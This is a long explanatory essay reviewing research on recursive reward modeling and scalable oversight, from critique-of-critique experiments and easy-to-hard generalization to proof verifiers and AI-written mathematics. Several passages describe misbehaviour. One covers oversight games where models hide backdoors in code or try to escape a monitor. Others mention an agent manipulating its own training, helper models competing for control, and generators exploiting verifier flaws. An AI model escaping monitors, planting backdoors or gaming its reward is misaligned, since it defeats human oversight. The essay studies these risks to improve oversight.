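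A person could check each of these papers carefully and find no mistake, because the mistake is in how the papers were combined. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are harder to notice. AIs that do research may share errors if they have the same weights and training data, and the people who review their work may share errors too. A group of papers can also be dependent even if every pair in it is independent. And a change in the agent can make many papers wrong at once. For example, if it learns to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable.

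Picking a few key papers requires people to trust whoever picks them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from forecasting and from safety engineering, where engineers can map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check more easily. A separate agent would test the new studies by trying to predict the original research's conclusions from them alone.

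The objection applies most strongly when people must estimate a probability from many pieces of weak evidence. It matters less when one finding can settle the question, as when a helper finds a bug in a program and a person confirms it. The novel is somewhere in between. If the helpers that judge the plot and the prose are copies of one model biased toward melodrama, praise from both is little better as evidence than praise from one.

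### Broad training without helpers

The other objection is that training on narrow subtasks may not be needed. Bowkis and colleagues describe a suggestion that skills will carry over to tasks people cannot judge well if developers keep extending reinforcement learning to more tasks, mostly ones with checkable results. They cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

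There are good reasons for this view. Each level of helpers takes human time and can add errors, and training a single general model would avoid both. Models already do well at some tasks with no clear standard of success, such as writing. A related hope, known as weak-to-strong generalization, is that a capable model can learn from a less capable supervisor without copying the supervisor's mistakes. For instance, the model may already be able to recognize sound code, so that imperfect labels are enough to show what people want. Researchers can test this on tasks whose answers they know.

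Recursive reward modeling also relies on some generalization, since a helper trained on familiar novels has to stay accurate on new ones. If that works, the novelist's own skill might generalize in the same way. The best reply is that the helper has a narrower job, and people can check a sample of its work more easily than they can judge an entire book.

Bowkis and colleagues do not think that models' success at writing shows that skills carry over from mathematics or code. Writing has no clear standard, but people can still give reliable feedback on it, so models may write well because developers trained them on similar tasks, using human feedback or the model's own criticism. This explanation would not extend to tasks on which human feedback is unreliable.

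They then consider choosing a training task that closely resembles the real one. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since both tasks require understanding why models behave as they do. But if those tests do not measure honesty well, the agent may learn only to predict their results. To find out whether its skill carries over, people would have to judge the experiments it designs, which they could not do in the first place.

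The Institute's reply shows that people might be unable to confirm that the skill has generalized, but it could still have done so. A developer could train a model this way and get good work from it without knowing how good the work was. Bowkis and colleagues also propose getting indirect evidence from tasks that experts can judge and novices cannot, or from research projects that finished after the model's training data ended. Success there would make the view more plausible, though people would still have to extrapolate to tasks that no expert can judge.

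Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to close this gap. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict it, or they could improve people's ability to judge the real task, perhaps by splitting it up and using helpers. Developers could then train on the easier task, which may be cheaper, and use the helpers only to check whether the skill had carried over. Broad training and recursive reward modeling might therefore work better together than alone.

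Developers may still prefer broad training if helpers produce less capable systems. Evan Hubinger considered whether they do in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* and left the question open. He noted that if a hierarchy of people cannot reproduce flashes of insight, a model trained to imitate it will fail at tasks that need them. Recursive reward modeling has an advantage here because its agents can have ideas that no person would. They can also learn long-term strategies that a system rewarded for immediate approval would not.

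Hubinger warned that both of these advantages could also make the agents more dangerous. If the models in the hierarchy developed different final goals, they might compete for control of it, which would make the system less capable and less safe. He also compared the method with debate. In theory, ideal debaters who can question each other's earlier claims can convince a judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems much harder than those in NP. The comparable result he gives for recursive reward modeling reaches only NP. But he thought the difference might matter very little in practice, because no real model is an ideal debater.

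The objections concern different conditions of the induction. In his argument about checking, Wentworth denies that judging is easier than producing at every level. In his argument about organisations, he denies that narrow subtasks can always cover a hard task and that people can put the parts together. Yudkowsky also denies that people can put the parts together, at least while understanding the result well enough to keep it trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that every subtask is easy enough to judge and deny that existing methods can combine the judgements correctly. Their point that errors with a shared cause do not cancel out is also a reason to doubt that errors stay bounded.

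People who expect broad training to be enough can accept all five conditions. But they must assume that the agent itself stays reliable on tasks where nobody can check it, which is a stronger assumption than the condition that helpers stay accurate on harder outputs.

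## Is judging easier than doing, and is it still easier one level up?

The induction works only if judging is easier than producing at every level people use. Leike and Wentworth argued about this with examples such as phones, refrigerators and conference papers. Experiments can measure the difference in difficulty, but the results depend heavily on what the experimenters compare.

### A fair comparison

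The gap between producing and judging is the difference between how well people do a task and how well they judge other attempts at it. Suppose people answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they can tell whether somebody else's answer is right 70% of the time, judging looks easier than answering.

But a coin flip gets half of the verdicts right, while a random choice among four options is right only a quarter of the time. The usual correction for guessing is:

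(accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

This gives 47% for answering and 40% for judging, so the people in this example are slightly worse at judging. A judge's score also depends on how many of the answers are right. If 90% are right, a judge who approves everything scores 90% without catching any mistakes.

A fair test of whether judging is easier than answering also has to give both the same total effort. A judge who reads two worked solutions benefits from the time two other people spent on them, so a fair test would compare this judge with three people who each answer the question and take a majority vote. With AI systems, the equivalent is to allow the same amount of computation for answering as for judging.

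### Criticism of criticism

The experiments in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* come close to this standard. The researchers recruited 32 university graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, and gave them five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each. The tests covered school mathematics, English reading, Chinese reading, puzzles about figures, and reasoning questions from China's civil service exam.

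At the first stage, people answered a question and explained their answer. At the second, a person saw the question and two of these answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer. At the third, a person saw the question, both answers and two critiques, wrote a critique of the critiques and chose an answer. Everyone had up to 20 minutes per question, and the researchers assigned the work at random so that each person took part at several stages. The answer options were the same at every stage, so guessing helped equally throughout.

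On the mathematics test, accuracy rose from 66.29% for answers to 82.50% for critiques and 90.62% for critiques of critiques. It also rose at both steps on the other four tests. People's confidence rose or stayed the same. Average time fell from about 18 minutes to 10 on the Chinese test, but rose slightly on the mathematics test, from 14.6 minutes to 15.5.

Much of the rise came from seeing earlier attempts. Each person criticising critiques could see four earlier verdicts, two from answers and two from critiques. Counting these as votes and breaking ties at random would have scored 81.25% in mathematics. So about 15 of the 24 percentage points required no new judgement, and the remaining 9 are the best evidence that people's judgement added something.

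The researchers also controlled for effort. They counted a critique of critiques as five units of work, because it relies on two answers and two critiques, and compared it with majority votes that took about the same work:

| Test | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |
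| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |

Comparing the last two columns tests whether judging is still easier one level up. Both use criticism and about the same effort, but only the last adds a second level. The second level gained 4 points in mathematics, between 0 and 3 on the other tests, and nothing in Chinese reading. With 64 questions per test, 4 points is fewer than three questions, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers tried a third level only in mathematics and English, where it beat votes among second-level critiques by about 3 and 4 points respectively.

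The results therefore give stronger support for judging over answering than for adding more levels of judging. The setup was also rather favorable to critics, because everyone ended by answering the question. A critic who distrusted the earlier work could ignore it and solve the problem from scratch, which is not possible for someone judging a novel they could not have written.

The researchers then asked the same people to judge AI systems on harder questions. On their own, people got 44% of the mathematics questions right, while the larger of two Qwen2.5 models got 63%. People who criticised that model's answers did better than either, at 69%. This is encouraging because the judges were weaker than the model they were judging. But judging at higher levels helped unevenly. In mathematics, people who judged the model's critiques scored 70%, and those who judged its critiques of critiques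 scored 66%. In English, people scored 67% when criticising answers, 64% when judging critiques and 72% when judging critiques of critiques.

The researchers had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because they wanted questions on which its answers varied. This leaves out mistakes that the model makes every time, which are among those overseers most need to catch. When two attempts disagree, the judge can tell that at least one is wrong, but a repeated mistake gives no such warning.

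### AI systems as critics

Recursive reward modeling would hand much of the judging to AI systems, so it matters whether they can do it too. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and larger models wrote more helpful ones. But even the large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques.

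Later results, including Leike's "resounding 'maybe'" about a model that finds bugs in code, have been mixed. In the recursive self-critiquing experiments, AI systems mostly failed to improve on their first answers by criticising them, and further levels of criticism did not change this. Some models did improve on questions they often got wrong, but the size of the gain depended on the subject. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 25.7% to 39.6% with one level of criticism, and further levels added nothing. On competition mathematics, it rose only from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level and 35.9% with three.

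A breakdown of the cases suggests that criticism so often failed to help because the Qwen model mostly agreed with whatever it read. When one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time, little better than picking one at random. When both were wrong, it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time. Gemma 2, a smaller model, found it 13.6% of the time, but it also went wrong more than a third of the time when both answers were right.

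These were small models that nobody had trained specifically to criticise, and models have improved a lot since. The researchers suggest training models to find the critical errors in an argument. So the experiments show that being able to answer questions doesn't automatically make a model able to judge answers, but they don't show that AI systems can't judge.

### Judges who expect the model to be right

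The people who train A₂ will usually know that their helper is reliable, which may make them worse at noticing its mistakes. This would be an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with people who knew that a model was usually but not always right.

In one of their two experiments, 192 people answered two-option questions in fields they did not know well. They could discuss the questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both options. Reading both sides made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

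This result may be better than it sounds. GPT-4 was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 10-point improvement on those would add just 2.5 points to overall accuracy, and a small loss on the rest could cancel it. Agents in training can exploit the mistakes a judge accepts, so a method that catches more of them could be useful even if the judge's overall accuracy stays the same.

In their other experiment, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and half of them also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance didn't help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. A person who has checked a helper's report will therefore sound surer than one who hasn't, but may be no safer to rely on.

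The experiments also suggest a stricter baseline, which is to always agree with GPT-4. Somebody who did this in the first experiment would have been right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether an oversight method beats this baseline.

They applied the same thinking to a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. That might be partly because people talked longer about harder questions. But it also fits a simple explanation of the original result, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can beat both the person and the model even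 if the person can't tell when the model is wrong, but it works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI systems did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. They also describe experiments in which a model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed with stronger models more often and so became less accurate. If this carries over to helpers, a more capable helper will not always make its user a better judge.

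### Many small steps or one large one

Recursive reward modeling tries to keep each level close to the one below, so that nobody has to judge something far beyond them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how much this helps. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

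- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** A judge who cannot see the source text decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code.** An attacker hides a malicious function in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer inspects the code.
- **Wargames.** An AI system in a role-playing game tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to prevent it.

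They measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games out of eleven. Each model had one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines showing how skill in each role grew with general ability.

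From these lines they calculated the chance of safely overseeing a system 400 points above the first overseer, using the number of steps that worked best. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and it generally fell further as the gap grew.

After correcting for guessing, Debate has the worst score of the four games, at about 3%. Its uncorrected score is by far the highest, but a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. Random players almost never win the other three games, so the correction barely changes those scores.

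To calculate the chance that oversight succeeds over several steps, Engels and colleagues assume that a successfully overseen model can be trusted to oversee the next one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed.

An invented example shows which effect is larger. Suppose again that the final system is 400 points above the first overseer, and that overseers and opponents both improve at the same rate as general ability. In one game, an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, while in another the two are evenly matched.

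| Number of steps | Overseer favoured: each step | Overseer favoured: all steps | Evenly matched: each step | Evenly matched: all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

Two steps beat one only when the game favours the overseer, and even then four steps are worse than two. Under these assumptions, adding steps can help only when judging is already easier than producing. If overseers improve faster than their opponents, as they did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, more steps become worthwhile as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

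The percentages are too rough to use as forecasts for recursive reward modeling. Engels and colleagues calculated how chains of overseers would perform without running any, and they assumed the steps were independent. The models also played opponents because a prompt told them to, not because training had made them deceptive. In recursive reward modeling, people would take part at every level and might notice a failure before it reached the top. The calculation is most useful as a reason to measure whether judges improve faster than the systems they judge.

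### Proofs that arrive faster than people can check them

In October 2026 mathematicians received far more proofs than they could check, even though mathematical proofs are close to the complexity theorists' ideal of something hard to find and easy to check.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the results came from trying about 4,000 problems. One manuscript is 199 pages long and claims a major advance toward the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

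A computer has checked fewer than half of the results. Leech and colleagues counted complete proofs for 42% of the 372 groups, or about 156, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a lower figure, about a third. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification.

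Nobody seems to have published a count of the manuscripts that independent mathematicians have checked, but individual reports suggest that checking is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release said its involvement did not validate the results.

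Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised another fourteen, some for faulty proofs and others for smaller problems such as an outdated citation. Fakti reports that OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

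Seventeen out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only problems noticed in the first few days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He was most worried about those without a Lean proof. Some manuscripts are also hard to read. Infobae mentions a mathematician who could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

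Lean leaves the judge much less to check. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For the 199-page manuscript, Leech and colleagues say that this statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. A helper in recursive reward modeling is supposed to reduce the judge's work in the same way.

The remaining judgement still needs care. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper.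 Hansen thought that the Lean code did solve the problem, but by a different argument. A valid Lean proof therefore does not guarantee that the written proof is sound.

Putting a proof into Lean can be faster than finding it. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve Navier–Stokes and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Formalisation is also getting faster. In September, a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November, Quanta Magazine reports, the company said it could do this in 30 hours. The backlog of proofs not yet checked by computer may therefore shrink quickly.

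Human understanding has not kept up in the same way. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the fundamental forces. Five physicists took about two weeks to satisfy themselves that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They do "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

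This may be enough for deciding whether a theorem is true, but nobody can write nine lines that state exactly what makes a novel good or an economic policy wise, and then have a computer check the rest.

The manuscripts also show that the number of judgements matters, as well as the difficulty of each one. Even if checking a proof takes an expert less effort than finding it would, the number of experts is limited, and a model can produce another proof in a few hours. The problem is worse in training, because reinforcement learning can require judgements on many thousands of attempts. People could judge only a sample, and a reward model or a trained verifier would have to judge the rest.

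## Does an evaluator trained on easy tasks work on harder ones?

A trained verifier could check proofs much faster than mathematicians can, but it would have learned from proofs that people could already judge. Every helper in recursive reward modeling has the same problem, which is why condition 3 of the induction requires helpers to stay accurate on harder outputs.

A helper is useful only if the agent does better with it than after training on easy tasks alone. Some people expect broad training to be enough by itself. If they are right, even an accurate helper may not be worth having.

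### Easy training data without a helper

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how far a model gets by itself. Their main experiments used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and four sets of questions that included third-grade science and college physics. They sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty, such as school grade, number of reasoning steps and how badly smaller models did on them. They then tested the model on hard questions after giving it hard examples, easy examples or none, and calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

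(score with easy − score with none) ÷ (score with hard − score with none)

Suppose the model gets 40% of the hard questions right with no examples, 50% with hard examples and 48% with easy ones. The easy examples then provide 80% of the improvement that the hard examples do. In the experiments, this share was usually between 70% and 100%.

Ten examples in the prompt were often enough. Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics, so it must have had most of the knowledge already. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew this knowledge out, and don't claim they taught the model new skills. They also could not rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions during its original training.

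The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples provided 74% of the benefit of college examples, and third-grade examples provided 57%.

Training on easy data can even work better than training on hard data, because people make more mistakes when they label hard questions. Hase and colleagues tested this by adding wrong labels, twice as many to the college questions as to the high-school ones. Once 10% of the high-school labels were wrong, a model trained on high-school questions did better on college questions than one trained on college questions. This supports avoiding judgements that people cannot make reliably, as recursive reward modeling does, but it also supports doing without that method's helpers.

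### Adding an evaluator

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels, and treated the first three levels as easy. The models could learn from full solutions to the easy problems but had only the questions for the hard ones. The researchers trained one model to solve the easy problems and another, the evaluator, to score solutions to them. They then used the evaluator on the hard problems.

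The evaluator worked well for choosing among attempts. The solver wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose the answer by a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores. This beat a plain majority vote, and by more on the hard problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% accuracy across all difficulty levels. A plain vote among 256 attempts by a solver of the same size, also trained on easy problems, had reached at most 46.0%.

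A test on programming problems shows how an evaluator held up as the difficulty rose. It learned only from introductory problems, then picked the best of 16 programs at three levels:

| Problems | One attempt | Evaluator's pick from 16 | At least one of 16 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

When at least one of the programs worked, the evaluator picked a working one about 68% of the time on introductory problems, 58% on interview problems and 38% on competition problems. Harder problems had fewer working programs to find, which explains part of the drop. The competition figure is only three problems out of eight. The evaluator was clearly still useful one level above its training, but there is too little evidence to tell whether it was useful two levels above.

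Recursive reward modeling uses the helper (here, the evaluator) to train the agent, and the results of doing this were much weaker. Sun and colleagues first trained a smaller solver by reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, with the known final answers as the reward. This raised its accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.1%. When training also used the evaluator's scores and included hard problems for it to score, accuracy reached 14.9%. With a better set of example solutions, accuracy started at 14.9%, rose to 15.3% after training on easy problems alone, and reached 16.0% with the evaluator and hard problems.

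The evaluator added two correct answers each time on the test's 262 hard problems. It raised accuracy more on the easy problems, by about 3 percentage points, so some of the gain on hard problems may have come from better feedback on the easy ones. With another training method, adding hard problems for the evaluator to score lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than solvers do. Their experiments on choosing among attempts support this, but their training experiments give little evidence that the evaluator helped. The solver also did quite well without the evaluator. After training only on solutions to easy problems, it solved 14.9% of the hard problems, slightly more than the 13.7% solved by a solver trained on solutions at every difficulty level.

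### Hard for people or hard for models

A year later, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were less optimistic about training on easy data. They sorted questions by how hard AI models find them. For each of six sets of questions, they collected published results for more than 4,000 models and fitted a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

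This works like an Elo rating. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and a model one point above that has a 73% chance. The researchers split each set into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most on groups of questions about as hard as the training group. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier, and some models did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest group did well on the next few groups, but the benefit dropped quickly in the harder half.

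Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated generalization because they measured difficulty in human terms. On the MATH problems, the number of reasoning steps had almost no correlation with difficulty for models (−0.08). The hard questions in the earlier studies may therefore have included many that are easy for models.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by how well smaller models answered them and still found strong generalization. They also trained their models differently, mostly by putting a few examples in the prompt or making small adjustments to the model. Kordi and colleagues retrained all of the model's parameters, in some cases on fewer than 80 questions, which may do damage unrelated to difficulty. They also compared each retrained model with the same model before retraining, whereas Hase and colleagues compared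 training on easy data with training on hard data.

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Hase and colleagues found that easy and hard examples in the prompt worked equally well, and Kordi and colleagues found that training on any group made almost no difference. Both also found that large gaps in difficulty are a problem.

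Neither result contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim about evaluators, because Kordi and colleagues trained models only to answer questions. A direct test would train each evaluator on one group of questions and have it judge answers to questions from the other groups.

In recursive reward modeling, difficulty for people determines which tasks they can use to train a helper, while difficulty for models determines where the helper makes mistakes. If the two are nearly unrelated, people can't expect the helper's mistakes to fall on the tasks they find hard. The helper might judge a doctoral proof correctly but misjudge something a schoolchild could get right.

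### A verifier with its own verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built the closest thing to a working version of the proposal. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, they aimed to train a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Checking the final answer does not work for this, because many proofs have no final answer and a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. They built the system in four stages.

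1. Mathematicians scored a sample of an earlier model's proofs of contest problems. A complete proof got 1, one with minor errors got 0.5 and a fatally flawed one got 0. The researchers trained a verifier to describe a proof's faults and predict its score.
2. The verifier could get full reward for the right score even if it had invented the faults. So mathematicians also scored its descriptions, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. They then trained the verifier again, with a reward that depended on both the score and the description.
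3. They trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as the reward.
4. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find. For each new proof, the researchers ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If enough of the harshest reports held up, the proof got their score. If no fault held up, it got 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts, then trained the verifier on the new labels and repeated the cycle.

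The generator also had to assess its own proof. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. If it wrote a fatally flawed proof and rated it perfect, it got nothing, but it could get 0.24 by describing the flaws accurately. It got the full reward of 1 only for a perfect proof and a correct assessment. Before this training, the generator tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

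People supplied the labels for the first two stages and, initially, for the fourth. In the fourth stage, experts read the faults that the verifier had reported, so they did not have to search each proof from scratch. Recursive reward modeling proposes this kind of help. In the last two rounds, an automatic labeling procedure replaced the experts entirely, whereas recursive reward modeling would have kept them involved. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

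The second stage raised the average quality of the verifier's descriptions, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier also supplied the reward for this improvement, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier scores highly, rather than better descriptions. The verifier's scores for proofs did not become more accurate, but the better descriptions should make its reports easier for people to check.

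After the full process, the generator beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects on 91 contest-level problems. Its own verifier graded those results, but human experts graded its work on three contests. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

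The experts' marks are good evidence that the verifier worked on hard problems. For each problem, the system kept improving a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of rounds. When the system fully solved a problem, its proof had passed all 64 checks, and when it failed, it could usually identify what was wrong. But these results come from the finished system using extensive search, so they cannot show how much each stage contributed or how well a generator trained without the verifier would have done.

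The labelling procedure also can't catch flaws that the verifier always misses. Repeated readings help if the verifier has some chance of noticing a flaw. If that chance is 5% per reading and the readings are independent, all 64 readings will miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the verifier can never see the flaw, the procedure gives the proof a perfect score, and the next verifier learns to approve others like it.

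### How often proof verifiers are right

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians with PhD-level training judged 888 proofs that AI models had written for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Models then judged the same proofs. A loose score counts only whether the model's verdict is right, and a strict score also requires its reasons to match the experts'. Both scores combine the share of valid proofs that the model accepts with the share of flawed proofs that it rejects, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

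General-purpose models did rather badly, and the best strict score was 65.1, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Several models were far too lenient. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones. Models that were better at writing proofs were not necessarily better at judging them. On a set of doctoral problems, the better provers rejected more of the flawed proofs but also tended to reject more of the valid ones. When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it had nearly always mistaken a harmless omission or choice of notation for a real error.

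Specialised training helped a lot. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert judgements and 1,200 proofs that AI models had repaired, then tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen. These are the loose scores as they added each part of the training:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
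| Before special training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting only after eight approvals | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

The repaired proofs made the biggest difference. Most of the earlier training examples contained errors, which had made the verifier too quick to reject.

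Training on reasons as well as verdicts also seems to have helped the verifier reject flawed proofs, which supports DeepSeek's decision to reward sound descriptions. The improvement was measured against experts' verdicts, but on only 94 proofs, so the 5-point difference could be due to chance. The model that graded the reasons could also compare them with an expert's analysis, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't have.

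Even the best verifier in the table would give a generator plenty of mistakes to exploit, because it accepts 15% of flawed proofs. If 30% of a generator's proofs are valid, the share of accepted proofs that are flawed is:

(0.7 × 0.15) ÷ (0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.794) ≈ 31%

Training would reward all of these, and the share could grow as the generator learned which flaws get through.

The trained verifier's training and test proofs came from the same benchmark, so its results do not show whether it can judge harder proofs than it learned from. The results for general-purpose models are more suggestive, because these models got worse at proving on harder problems but not at judging. On average, they wrote valid proofs for 46% of the undergraduate problems and 38% of a set of 31 doctoral problems. Their average strict score for judging proofs was 59 on those doctoral problems and 58 over all 888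 proofs. However, Kong and colleagues had deliberately kept proofs on which a verifier was unsure, so the proofs may have been about equally hard to judge at both levels.

### Rubrics from easier competitions

A helper can also carry over what it has learned in the form of a rubric, a written list of criteria. Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ADAPRA* with an agent that enters past competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts contests to build the most accurate predictive models. The agent ran on the open-weights model Qwen3-Coder-Next, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed its work.

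The researchers found the criteria by having Claude compare the agent's better and worse attempts at 38 easy competitions, most of which used tabular data. Claude condensed 519 observations into 17 criteria, such as whether the agent compared its first working model with at least one stronger type of model. The researchers added two more criteria, then used the same 19 on 54 harder competitions, which included images, sound, text and molecules.

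Claude reviewed the agent's files at regular intervals, ran its own checks and reported any important criteria that the agent was failing. In one competition, the agent had to recognise spoken commands, but a wrong file path made every test recording load as silence. The agent labelled all 158,538 recordings "unknown" without an error message. Claude noticed that every recording had the same predicted probabilities and traced the problem to the path.

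The table gives the agent's average percentile on the competition leaderboards, counting the best of five attempts:

| Feedback | Easy competitions | Hard competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Claude with the 19 fixed criteria | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| Claude, free to add criteria | 69.0 | 36.1 |

The fixed criteria added 6.5 points on the easy competitions and 6.3 on the hard ones, so almost all of the benefit carried over. The hard competitions are the fairer test, because the criteria came from the agent's attempts at the easy ones. Naik and colleagues think the criteria transferred because they describe mistakes that this agent makes in any field. On both sets, the agent's most common failures were trying too few kinds of model and repeating nearly identical experiments. Criteria that Claude added for particular competitions helped more on the hard set, where each subject has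 its own pitfalls, such as predicting a negative time until an earthquake.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the criteria. None of the main comparisons had Claude review the work without them, so its general knowledge of data science may account for some of it. Not every reviewer helped, though. A small model trained to judge each step lowered the agent's percentile to 54.6 on the easy competitions and 23.1 on the hard ones.

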